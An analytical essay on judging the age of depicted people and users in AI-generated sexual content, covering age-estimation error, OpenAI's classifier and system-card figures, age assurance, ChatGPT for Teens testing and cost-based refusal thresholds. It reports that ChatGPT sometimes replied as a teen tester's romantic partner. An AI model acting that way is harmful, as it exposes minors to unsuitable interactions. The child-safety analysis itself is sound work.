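An error score of 0 is perfect and a score near 1 is very poor. Suppose the average guess for a face is 17 and the software estimates 20. If the raters mostly agreed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the error score is 0.86. If they disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 4 years, the same estimate scores 0.25. This is a fair way to measure agreement with a crowd, but it has the wrong effect for child safety because it penalizes errors least when people can't agree whether the figure is a minor.

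A safety team also has to turn the raters' guesses into a yes-or-no label. If 30% of viewers would take a generated figure for a minor, a panel of five that decides by majority has a 16% chance of labeling the figure a minor. If one vote out of five is enough, the chance is 83%. A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for pictures that divided the raters, where the choice of rule matters most.

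Age is even harder to judge in drawings. People perceive age in very simple shapes. In experiments published in 1975, Pittenger and Shaw altered the outline of a head in profile with a mathematical transformation that resembles skull growth, and viewers were highly consistent in judging which outlines looked older. With Mark, they later obtained similar results with drawings of animals and Volkswagen Beetles (1979). Viewers can thus agree on which of two figures looks older even when neither has an age, but that doesn't help them decide whether a figure is above or below 18.

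Artistic style makes a character's age harder to judge. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the features that make babies and young animals look appealing, such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks. Many cartoonists give adults the same features. A viewer who knows the style compares a character with others drawn the same way, and may recognise a middle-aged teacher by her clothes, posture and place in the scene. Someone new to the style may see a child, so two reasonable viewers would label the same picture differently.

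A buffer therefore works badly for drawings. If software trained on photographs estimates that every adult drawn in a certain style is about 14, a cut-off of 25 will reject the whole style. Lowering the cut-off until the adults pass would also let many of the children through. NIST's results can't help a developer find a better cut-off because NIST tested only photographs of real people. The developer needs examples from many styles, labelled by raters who know each style and by raters who don't. If the two groups disagree about a sexual picture, the default in the proposed rule applies and the system shouldn't show it.

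### What OpenAI has published about its image products

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives some of the most detailed public figures. When the company launched image generation in GPT-4o, it didn't let users edit uploaded photographs of children, even for harmless purposes. It enforced this with a classifier that labeled each upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children.

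The company tested it on nearly 4,000 images, some of them not realistic. Of 1,113 realistic pictures of children, it recognised 97%, missing about 33. Its precision for children was 80%, so one in five images it labelled as a child showed something else.

The classifier correctly labelled only 77.6% of 919 realistic adults, which leaves about 206 mistakes. It detected 99% of all realistic people, so missed detections can explain only about 20 of these mistakes. In the rest, it must have labelled an adult as a child. About one in five of the adults in the test would therefore have been unable to edit a photograph of themselves.

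The GPT-4o classifier was based on an earlier one for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The Sora classifier was meant to stop users from turning realistic pictures of children into videos, while allowing non-sexual cartoons of children. The *Sora System Card* (2024) gives its results in more detail.

| Images tested | Number | Labelled as a child | Label OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realistic children** | 1,589 | 1,555 (97.9%) | Child |
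| **Realistic adults** | 1,370 | 36 (2.6%) | Not a child |
| **Fictitious adults** | 965 | 7 (0.7%) | Not a child |
| **Fictitious children** | 1,050 | 323 (30.8%) | Not a child |

The table's percentages come from OpenAI's counts, because the company seems to have swapped its accuracy figures for the two groups of adults. Overall precision was 81%, but nearly nine in ten of the false alarms were cartoons or other fictitious pictures of children. Among realistic images, precision was almost 98%.

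The classifier left most of the fictitious children unflagged, as OpenAI intended. A service that has to block sexual drawings of minors needs those children flagged, so it can't expect the same accuracy from a classifier like this one. The Sora system had separate checks for sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI didn't publish their error rates. Classifiers for either purpose would benefit from considering the caption as well as the picture, as this one did, so that they can flag a reference to a minor even if the figure looks older.

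OpenAI didn't break down the Sora or GPT-4o results by age. A classifier could score 97% on a test made up of young children and elderly people and still be no better than chance at classifying 17-year-olds. NIST's results suggest that accuracy would be much lower on a test limited to people between 16 and 20.

The system cards for later products include fewer figures about minors. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that the system applied tighter limits when an uploaded image or video might show a minor. Its results for sexual content cover only adults. The system blocked 96% of prohibited material in general, and 98% when it involved a real person's likeness. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

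In the ChatGPT Images 2.5 test, the main version of the model showed a prohibited image for 0.52% of the prompts about sexual content, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages would match one failure for Images 2.5 and four for Images 2.0 in about 193 prompts, and OpenAI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. The category doesn't distinguish apparent minors from adults. OpenAI says it ran several other evaluations on risks to minors, but the system card doesn't include their results.

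A detailed list of failures would help people look for gaps, which is a reason to withhold some of this information. A company could still publish error rates for broad groups, such as photographs of people aged 13 to 17 and of adults under 25. NIST already does this for age estimation. Without such figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its current products judge apparent age better than the one it launched in March 2025.

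### Adults who look young

If an age check has a false positive rate of 5% for 30-year-olds, it will probably refuse some of them repeatedly rather than refusing each of them once in every 20 attempts. Estimates vary from photograph to photograph, but much of the error comes from a person's appearance and recurs across their photographs. Someone with a youthful face, or a medical condition that affects growth, may be refused nearly every time, while most people of the same age are never refused.

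OpenAI acknowledges in the Sora card that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups, so adults in those groups would be wrongly blocked more often. Several models in NIST's test overestimated the ages of girls born in East Africa, an error that gives minors less protection. Developers need to measure both errors for each group because an average can hide them.

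Much of this burden is avoidable if the system first checks whether the edit is sexual, as an assistant should with a story. Nobody's age matters when a user wants to brighten a holiday photograph or remove a stranger from the background. OpenAI's ban on editing realistic pictures of children was understandable for a new and powerful tool, but its classifier mistook so many adults for children that the ban also kept them from making ordinary changes to their own pictures. A rule limited to sexual or suggestive edits would affect far fewer people.

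A ban on intimate images of any real person, like the one X announced for Grok, makes the person's age irrelevant to those edits. An exception for adults who prove their age and consent would require the company to confirm that the user is the person in the photograph. The company would have to collect identity documents and compare faces, which is a lot of sensitive information to gather for one picture.

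On services that allow sexual images of invented adults, a wide age margin is easier to justify than for real people because no real person is refused, and the system can usually satisfy the request with a figure who is clearly middle-aged. But if the age estimator is biased, the margin will exclude adults of some ethnic groups more often than others, so the developer should check which groups are affected when it raises the cut-off.

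An age estimate alone shouldn't lead to a warning or a suspended account. At a cut-off of 25, even the idealised estimator would flag nine out of ten 21-year-olds, and almost all of them would have done nothing wrong.

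## Establishing the age of the user

Companies mainly use facial age estimation to check their customers' ages. An AI service may need to do the same, because a user's age determines whether the service may offer them adult content, even when everyone depicted is an adult.

Proof that a user is an adult never changes the rule against sexual content about minors. A user who has shown a passport still can't get a sexual scene about a 16-year-old, because the passport isn't evidence of the character's age.

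When users play themselves in a sexual roleplay, however, an assistant that mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult writes sexual content about a real minor. The assistant should stop the scene as soon as the user seems to be under 18, whatever age is on the account.

### Four ways to check

Methods of establishing a user's age are called "age assurance". *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, an October 2025 article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that chatbot companies need methods that work at scale and comply with regional laws, such as the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243. More reliable methods generally require more personal information.

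The simplest method is to ask. ChatGPT asks for an age at sign-up and automatically applies extra protections to people who say they are under 18. Self-declaration collects very little information, but a teenager who wants adult content only has to enter a false age. Adults are misclassified less often because they seldom have a reason to pose as children, but an adult who enters the wrong year still needs a way to fix it. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users can see their account's age category but can't edit their date of birth there, so they have to verify their age instead.

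Behavioural prediction is meant to catch users who give a false age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model combines, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they gave. The help page also lists the general topics they discuss. This method can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. A teacher who spends every weekday on school assignments could look like a pupil, and a new account provides little data.

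Predicting a user's age requires no documents, but the company has to analyse people's habits and conversations, including those of adults who will never ask for adult content. Predictions can also change, so ChatGPT may move a longtime adult user into its teen version. OpenAI then notifies the user, who can appeal by verifying their age through Persona, a separate company.

Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Age estimates based on a selfie are typically wrong by a few years, so they can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The check also requires users to hand over an image of their face. Adults who fail it because they look young can appeal with an identity document.

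An identity document is the best evidence for users near the age limit because it gives an exact birth date. Most remaining errors probably come from forged or borrowed documents, and Persona makes borrowing harder by comparing the photo with a selfie. But users have to reveal their legal name, and adults without an accepted document may have no way to prove their age. OpenAI says Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. The help page gives an email address for questions but doesn't describe a separate way to appeal a failed document check.

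People who don't want OpenAI to predict their age from their behaviour can object by email. But the only sure way the help page offers to stop the predictions is age verification, which requires giving Persona a selfie or a document and isn't available to some accounts.

### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would start letting verified adults create erotica in December. The investor Mark Cuban replied that he didn't see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building an age prediction system, and that ChatGPT would default to its under-18 version if it couldn't confidently confirm a user's age.

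The launch slipped into 2026, and OpenAI published its rules for younger users first. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), dated 18 December, introduced the Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. These commit the company to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging them to find support offline, treating them neither as young children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to everyone, so the ban on sexual content about minors is the same for users of any age.

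OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction by the time it published these principles, and it gave more detail about the system on 20 January 2026. That month it also briefed its wellbeing advisory council on the adult option, by then called adult mode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members unanimously opposed it. They warned that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would inevitably get past the age check. At that stage, the plan covered only text.

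OpenAI postponed adult mode again in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Some investors thought the likely profit too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation. Engineers also had trouble getting explicit writing from models trained to avoid it. When they used datasets containing sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI faced another problem that even a perfect check on users' ages wouldn't have solved. According to The Decoder, the company struggled to permit erotica while reliably blocking child sexual abuse material.

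OpenAI said it would research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. In September 2026, A Crítica described adult mode as postponed but not cancelled, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied.

OpenAI extended its protections for teenagers on 18 August by launching ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features within the ordinary app. ChatGPT turns it on for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and for anyone it predicts is under 18, as Constantin reported. The updated principles rule out first-person sexual roleplay with these users, even if it isn't explicit. This rule needn't stop a 15-year-old from getting help with a short story about a first crush, since that is neither sexual nor a roleplay.

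### The 12% error rate

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age predictor had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Several outlets repeated the figure, but they all relied on the Journal, so they don't independently confirm it, and they describe it differently. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the rate applied "at one point", and NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* places it at one stage of testing. Futurism, which attributes the figure to the Journal's inside sources, presents it as a continuing problem. OpenAI told the Journal that its predictor performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, a response that neither confirms nor corrects the figure.

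None of these outlets reports whose accounts OpenAI tested to measure the rate, how it knew the users' real ages or how much account history the predictor had. The figure is plausible as an internal result from one stage of development, but it isn't an established error rate for ChatGPT today. Neither of OpenAI's pages on age prediction gives an error rate.

The 12% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which minors OpenAI tested. NDTV also cites an internal estimate of about 100 million under-18 users a week, and 12% of that is 12 million. But minors who give their real age get the teen version anyway. If OpenAI tested only minors who had claimed to be adults, the 12% applies only to them and the total is below 12 million. If it tested all minors, the predictor probably recognised many of them from the age they gave and missed more than 12% of the rest. For example, if half of the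 minors gave their real age and the predictor recognised all of them, it missed 24% of the other half.

The Next Web reports a separate error rate of about 10%, which it takes to mean that the system could misclassify one in ten users. That figure is little help in judging how well the system identifies minors. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September. If about 100 million of them were minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would miss every minor and still be wrong about no more than a tenth of users.

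### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

In January, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised Grok for not adequately identifying users under 18. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, then examined ChatGPT. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half of the prompts between 13 July and 17 August, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

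Most of the accounts were registered with ages from 13 to 17, and several with an age of 19. The testers entered these ages themselves and were never asked for proof. They didn't test image generation or voice. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new version.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a romance was only implied, and sometimes replied as if it were the tester's partner.

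To test age detection, the institute used the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats. They discussed school, puberty and relying on their parents, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. Some of its replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the testers saw no extra safeguards or request to verify their age.

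OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, the company says it deliberately relies on several signals rather than a stated age alone, and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. The seven-day test may therefore have ended too soon to show whether the predictor works. OpenAI also says users get some added protections during the wait, though the institute saw no sign of them.

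ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active. This complaint affects the institute's findings on alerts to parents, but not those on roleplay or age detection. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.

A two-week wait is a weakness even if the age prediction is eventually right. Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is already a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that users would get the under-18 version if it wasn't confident about their age, but by its own account the protections during the wait are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

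### When the user's age is uncertain

OpenAI has a good reason not to reclassify an account because of one message, since the user might be a parent copying out a child's question or a novelist writing as a 13-year-old narrator. But an assistant can decline a sexual request without knowing whether the user is 13. If the user is 13, the service can't offer them sexual content, and if the 13-year-old is a character in the scene, the rule about depicted minors forbids it. The assistant should act on such a message immediately within the conversation, while the prediction system takes longer to decide about the account.

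A service can also wait until someone requests adult content before asking for proof of age. Most people want help with things like spreadsheets and recipes, where their age hardly affects the answer. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI treat users as underage unless it has verified that they are adults. That would protect more teenagers, but it would also require proof of age from hundreds of millions of adults, many of whom don't want erotica.

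How a service combines its age checks can matter as much as their accuracy. Suppose a predictor mistakes 12% of 17-year-olds for adults, and a selfie check passes 8% of 17-year-olds, which is about the median in the US government's tests at a cut-off age of 25. The table assumes that the two checks err independently and that every 17-year-old takes any check available.

| What the service requires for adult content | 17-year-olds who get through | What adults have to do |
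|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | 12% | Nothing, but those it misjudges have no appeal |
| **Prediction, with a selfie as the appeal** | 19% | Take a selfie only if the predictor misjudges them |
| **A selfie from everyone** | 8% | Take a selfie |
| **Both prediction and a selfie** | 1% | Take a selfie and pass both checks |

Offering a selfie as an appeal lets more teenagers through because those the predictor correctly identified as teenagers can use it too (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.08 = 0.19). That may be acceptable when the appeal only lifts limits on ordinary features. For sexual content, a service should require users to pass both checks and let adults who fail either one show a document. If a user's age is still uncertain, the service can withhold only the sexual content.

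### Showing identification to read fiction

An adult can buy an erotic novel with cash and read it without anyone recording it. They lose that privacy if they have to show their face or passport before an assistant will write a similar story. A data breach could link people's names to their sexual interests, and some adults would give up lawful reading to avoid the risk. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that, even without adult mode, adults wrongly placed in teen mode worried that getting out of it would invade their privacy.

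Some critics would ban erotic roleplay with chatbots even for adults. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation took this position in response to Altman's announcement, 404 Media reported. A ban would make age checks for erotica unnecessary, but adults would lose access to it.

The privacy objection is a good reason to limit age checks, but it doesn't justify having none. A bookseller can see that a customer is 12, while an assistant can't see who is typing. A service could reasonably use lighter checks for fiction than for roleplay, such as accepting a selfie for fiction but requiring a document for roleplay. A teenager who gets past the check and reads a story about two adults has seen something unsuitable, but no minor appears in it. In a sexual roleplay, the same teenager could become the person depicted.

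How much privacy users lose also depends on who receives the evidence. A separate company can check a user's age, delete the selfie or document, and tell the AI service only whether the user is over 18. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona is close to this, but OpenAI may also receive and store the user's date of birth, which it doesn't need once it knows the user is an adult.

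## Setting the level of caution

Under the proposed rule, an assistant doesn't produce sexual content about a character whose age is still unclear. But no document can settle an invented character's age, so almost any character's age is open to a little doubt. An assistant that refused whenever it had any doubt would refuse nearly every love scene. The rule therefore needs a limit on how much doubt is acceptable, and that limit depends on the harm that wrongly refusing and wrongly complying would each do.

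### What a false negative can cost

The most serious false negatives involve real children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that receives reports of suspected online child exploitation, identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. According to NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)*, many of the offenders knew the child and had direct access to them. Others altered existing abuse images, victimizing the same people again.

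Offenders also use generated pictures to blackmail children. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender generated one. Classmates make some of the generated pictures. In Britain, under-18s can ask a service called Report Remove for help getting sexual images of themselves taken offline. The service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software.

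The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, handled 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, up 7% from 291,730 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). AI accounts for a small but growing part of this. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that its analysts assessed in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 and often included real, recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the analysts assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. These figures count only what analysts found, so they would also rise if the analysts searched harder.

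NCMEC's totals need more careful reading. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gave 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but Amazon's AI division had sent 1.1 million of them, and none of those contained anything investigators could act on. The current version gives more than 400,000, which matches the earlier figure without Amazon's reports. About 200,000 of these don't contain enough information to show how anyone used AI. Another 145,000 concern users who ran an abuse file through an AI tool without a text prompt. About 37,000 concern people who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, or tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a prompt.

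Every realistic image also takes up investigators' time. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says its reporting line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and staff passed more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, to the police as urgent. Lifelike generated images make the urgent cases harder to find because someone has to work out whether there is a child to rescue. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files in had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated.

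All this is strong evidence that image tools without good safeguards do serious harm, but weaker evidence about unclear ages. Pandey noted that most of the images IWF assessed in early 2026 showed girls and children aged seven to 13, so few viewers would have doubted that they were looking at a minor. Many of NCMEC's reports concern people who uploaded abuse files, which has little in common with an assistant mistaking a 17-year-old character for a 19-year-old. There is no comparable count of the harm from such mistakes.

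### Whether fiction can harm a real child

A story about invented people has no victim in the way that a photograph does. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in 2002, and it is a serious objection to treating every failure to recognize a character as a minor as a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic ban sexual content about fictional minors regardless, but the objection still affects how cautious an assistant should be when it can't tell whether a character is a minor.

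One reply is that fiction may be about a real child. A user can give a character the name, school and appearance of a neighbour's daughter, and the assistant couldn't tell. Pictures raise a further problem, because an image model may have learned from photographs of abuse or may be altering one. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* argues that generated imagery revictimises the people whose images were used to make it. This argument is persuasive for images, but it doesn't apply to a story whose characters are wholly invented.

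Abusers can also show sexual stories or cartoons to a child to make abuse seem normal. The Court responded to this argument by saying that many innocent things can serve the same purpose. That response is less convincing for an assistant that will write a story in seconds to fit a particular child's life. It is unclear how often abusers use assistants this way. NCMEC received about 3,000 reports in 2025 in its category for other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat, but that category includes several kinds of conduct.

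The claim that such fiction encourages abuse by normalising it has the least evidence behind it. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined studies of men who had committed sexual offences online, mostly involving CSAM. About 12% had an official record of an earlier sexual offence involving physical contact, and in the few studies that asked the men, about 55% admitted to one. Only 2% were caught committing a new contact offence over the next one and a half to six years. These figures show that the two kinds of offending overlap, but not that the material caused the abuse, and the online offences mostly didn't involve fiction.

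*Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) suggests the opposite effect. It found that reported child sexual abuse fell after the country loosened its pornography laws in 1989, during a period when possessing CSAM was legal, and it proposes that some people used the material as a substitute for abuse. But the fall of communism changed much else in the country at the same time, including the police, so the study can't isolate the effect of pornography. Neither study supports a confident claim about how AI-written stories affect their readers.

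In *Virtual child pornography* (2002), the philosopher Neil Levy reviewed the evidence then available and found it inconclusive. He argued that such material is still wrong because it makes inequality sexually exciting, which in a sexist society contributes to the subordination of women. His argument doesn't depend on showing that the material harms any particular child, but readers who think fiction may depict unequal desire without endorsing it will reject his argument.

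The harm from a miss therefore depends on the medium. It is very high for an edited photograph of a real child, and still high for a realistic picture of an invented one, which can mislead investigators and encourage a market for such images. It is lowest and least certain for prose about people who don't exist. A company can apply the same ban to all three but require more certainty that a character is an adult for image editing than for writing.

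### What a false positive can cost

An adult who is wrongly refused usually loses a scene and a few minutes, but the loss grows when the same person is refused repeatedly. If an assistant wrongly refused 3% of permitted scenes at random, a novelist who asked for 50 would have a 78% chance of at least one wrong refusal. In practice the errors would cluster, so someone writing about university students would see far more of them than someone writing about pensioners. Some writers would stop asking about the subject altogether, and the company's refusal counts would not include the scenes they never requested.

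Caution can also burden some groups more than others. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson et al., 2021) surveyed social media users and found that transgender users reported more removals than others did. Platforms often removed their posts as adult content even though the users believed they had followed the rules. The study relied on users' own accounts, and moderation works differently on social media. The findings still give developers a reason to check whether their assistant treats a story of first love between two women at university as it would treat one between a man and a woman. Adults who look young, and disabled adults who depend on others for care, face a similar risk of unequal treatment.

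A refusal does a different kind of harm when it turns into an accusation. Few suspicions damage a person more than that of wanting to sexualise children, and a user who loses an account or is contacted by the police can't dismiss it as a software error. A company can reduce this harm without letting more prohibited content through, because the assistant can decline a scene without anyone concluding that the user did something wrong.

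### Choosing how much doubt to accept

One way to set the threshold is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a depicted person is a minor, *M* the cost of a miss (a false negative) and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal. The assistant should refuse when

p × M > (1 − p) × R

which is the same as

p > R / (M + R)

If writing sexual content about a minor is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the assistant should refuse whenever the probability that the character is a minor is above about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The buffer in a facial age check also makes the system refuse at a lower probability that the person is underage.

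The ban has no exceptions, but it is better understood as forbidding the assistant to produce the content when it recognises a minor, and forbidding it to ignore real doubt. No system can avoid every mistake when reading ambiguous sentences. If a company treated a missed minor as infinitely bad, the threshold for refusing would be zero, and the assistant would refuse a love scene between two surgeons in their fifties because it couldn't completely rule out a misreading.

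The formula has practical weaknesses too. Nobody knows how to measure harm to a child and a novelist's frustration on the same scale, so the ratio of *M* to *R* is a moral judgement expressed as a number. For an invented character, *p* can only mean the chance that careful readers would label the character a minor. The formula also includes only two options, refusing and complying. When a user has left the ages open, the assistant can write the characters as recognisable adults, which lowers *p* without a refusal.

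The alternative is to cap the share of cases involving minors that the system may miss, then choose whichever system wrongly refuses the fewest people within that cap. Child-safety teams may find this easier to defend because it doesn't ask them to say how many inconvenienced writers equal one sexualised child. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the general problem in 1933. For any cap, the best test compares how likely the evidence would be if the person were a minor with how likely it would be if they were an adult:

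L = P(evidence | minor) / P(evidence | adult)

The system refuses when *L* is above some cut-off *k*, set as high as the cap allows. The expected-cost rule also refuses when *L* is high enough, but its cut-off is

k = (R / M) × (1 − b) / b

where *b* is the base rate, the share of all requests that involve minors. Every cap therefore implies a ratio of costs, whether or not anyone has written it down.

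The two approaches differ when the share of requests that involve minors changes. Under the cost rule, a service where very few requests involve minors should become more lenient, because there are fewer misses to prevent and just as many adults to offend. A cap on the miss rate stays the same. Someone who thinks a minor deserves equal protection on every service will prefer the cap, while someone who cares about total harm will prefer the cost rule.

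### An invented example

In an invented example, an assistant receives 100,000 requests for sexual scenes, 1% of which involve minors. Screen A catches 98% of the requests involving minors and wrongly refuses 3% of the rest. Screen B is stricter, catching 99.5% and wrongly refusing 8%.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests involving minors that it catches** | 980 | 995 |
| **Misses** | 20 | 5 |
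| **Wrong refusals** | 2,970 | 7,920 |
| **Share of refusals that are correct** | 25% | 11% |

Screen B prevents 15 misses but adds 4,950 wrong refusals, or 330 for each miss prevented. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 330 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A miss is plainly that bad for an editor that works on photographs of real children. This is less obvious for prose about invented people, where a wrong refusal often blocks a scene that would harm nobody.

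A cap makes the choice quick, but the result depends on where the company sets it. If the system may miss up to 2% of requests involving minors, both screens qualify, and the company would choose A because it refuses fewer requests involving adults. If the cap is 1%, only B qualifies. A team that lowered the cap from 2% to 1% because it sounded more responsible would accept 4,950 more wrong refusals, perhaps without noticing.

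Both screens look quite different at other base rates, even though their accuracy hasn't changed.

| Share of requests that involve minors | A's refusals that are correct | B's refusals that are correct | Extra wrong refusals per miss avoided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 3% | 1% | 3,330 |
| **1%** | 25% | 11% | 330 |
| **10%** | 78% | 58% | 30 |

A company that doesn't know its base rate can't tell which row applies to it. It can estimate the rate by having reviewers label a random sample of all requests, including those the screen allowed. If reviewers label only flagged requests, the company will overestimate how common minor characters are.

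The company should set a limit for each medium on how many requests involving minors the screen may miss, then calculate how many wrong refusals that limit would cause. If avoiding one more miss would mean wrongly refusing thousands of adults, the company should try to improve the screen before making it stricter.

### What OpenAI's new classifier adds

OpenAI's November 2026 image classifier is an example of a better screen, with an estimated 48% fewer flags for about the same number of abusive images found. If Screen A improved by as much, it would still catch the same 980 requests, but its total refusals would fall from 3,950 to about 2,050, and its wrong refusals would fall by nearly two-thirds, to about 1,070. Choosing between Screens A and B could not achieve that. The comparison only illustrates the value of better accuracy, since the classifier doesn't assess fiction.

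Even with a better screen, a flag does not establish that a user did anything wrong. At invideo AI, another early tester of the classifier, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America. If the company had automatically banned every flagged user, it would have banned four times as many people as it did.

OpenAI offers the classifier only to organisations it has approved. To qualify, they need a way to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by ROOST, a group that makes free safety software. This is a good condition because it prevents a small company from installing the tool and treating its scores as final decisions.

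OpenAI also published results for different groups of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, it misses images of Black children at two and a half to four times the rate for other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and note that other developers publish nothing comparable, so their tools could be better or worse.

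An average can meet a cap while one group of children gets far less protection, so the cap should apply to each group separately. A company could lower the threshold for everyone until the worst-served group met the cap, but that would produce more false positives for all users. Better training data would avoid this trade-off, though OpenAI depends on outside organisations for the images. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags may hide the real cause.

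### Why each response needs its own standard of proof

Screen A may be acceptable for declining scenes, even though three-quarters of its refusals are wrong, because an adult who gets a polite refusal can revise the request. It would be indefensible for choosing whom to suspend, because it would lock out 2,970 people who had asked for something the service permits. If the company reported everyone the screen flagged, three out of four reports would concern scenes about adults.

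Even among the 980 correct refusals, some users may have meant no harm, because a refusal is correct if the depicted person is a minor, whatever the user had in mind. One user might be writing a serious novel about first love at 17, and another might have forgotten that a character was still at school. Evidence about the character can justify declining a request, but punishing the user would require evidence about the user.

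| Response | What the evidence should show | Who should decide | What an innocent user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | A depicted person is a minor, or their age is still unclear | The assistant | A scene and some time |
| **Warn** | The user appears to be seeking sexual content about a minor | An automated system, if the evidence is clear | Trust in the service, and willingness to write about the subject |
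| **Suspend** | The user's conduct as a whole shows a serious or repeated attempt | A trained reviewer who has read the context | Work, files and access to a tool they may need |
| **Report** | The facts suggest an offence that must be reported, or a real child in danger | A trained reviewer, without delay | Privacy and reputation, and possibly a police investigation |

The company should act at once, without going through these steps, if a user uploads a file that matches known CSAM or describes a child who is in danger now. The steps are for doubtful cases, and a fictional character's unclear age will rarely justify going beyond the first step.

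Human review makes the heavier responses more reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers read all 3,950 of Screen A's flags, confirm 95% of those that really involve a minor, and mistakenly confirm 2% of the others. They would make 931 correct confirmations and 59 mistaken ones, so 94% of confirmations would be right, up from 25% of flags before review. The 59 people affected by the mistakes would still need a way to object.

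The stricter screen, Screen B, would send those reviewers 8,915 flags, more than twice as many, to catch 15 more real cases. If the extra load made them hurry, they could easily miss more than 15 real cases. OpenAI advises outside developers to use human review for high-confidence or high-severity signals, and to write down in advance who reviews a case, who can act against a user and how urgent cases reach the right person. It also recommends that reviewers learn the limits of the automated tools, which should include how often a flag is wrong.

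### Warnings and pauses in ChatGPT

OpenAI's warnings, which come with removed conversations and 24-hour pauses, are a step between a refusal and a ban. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, the warnings are meant to interrupt people and point them towards help, and specialist support stays available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

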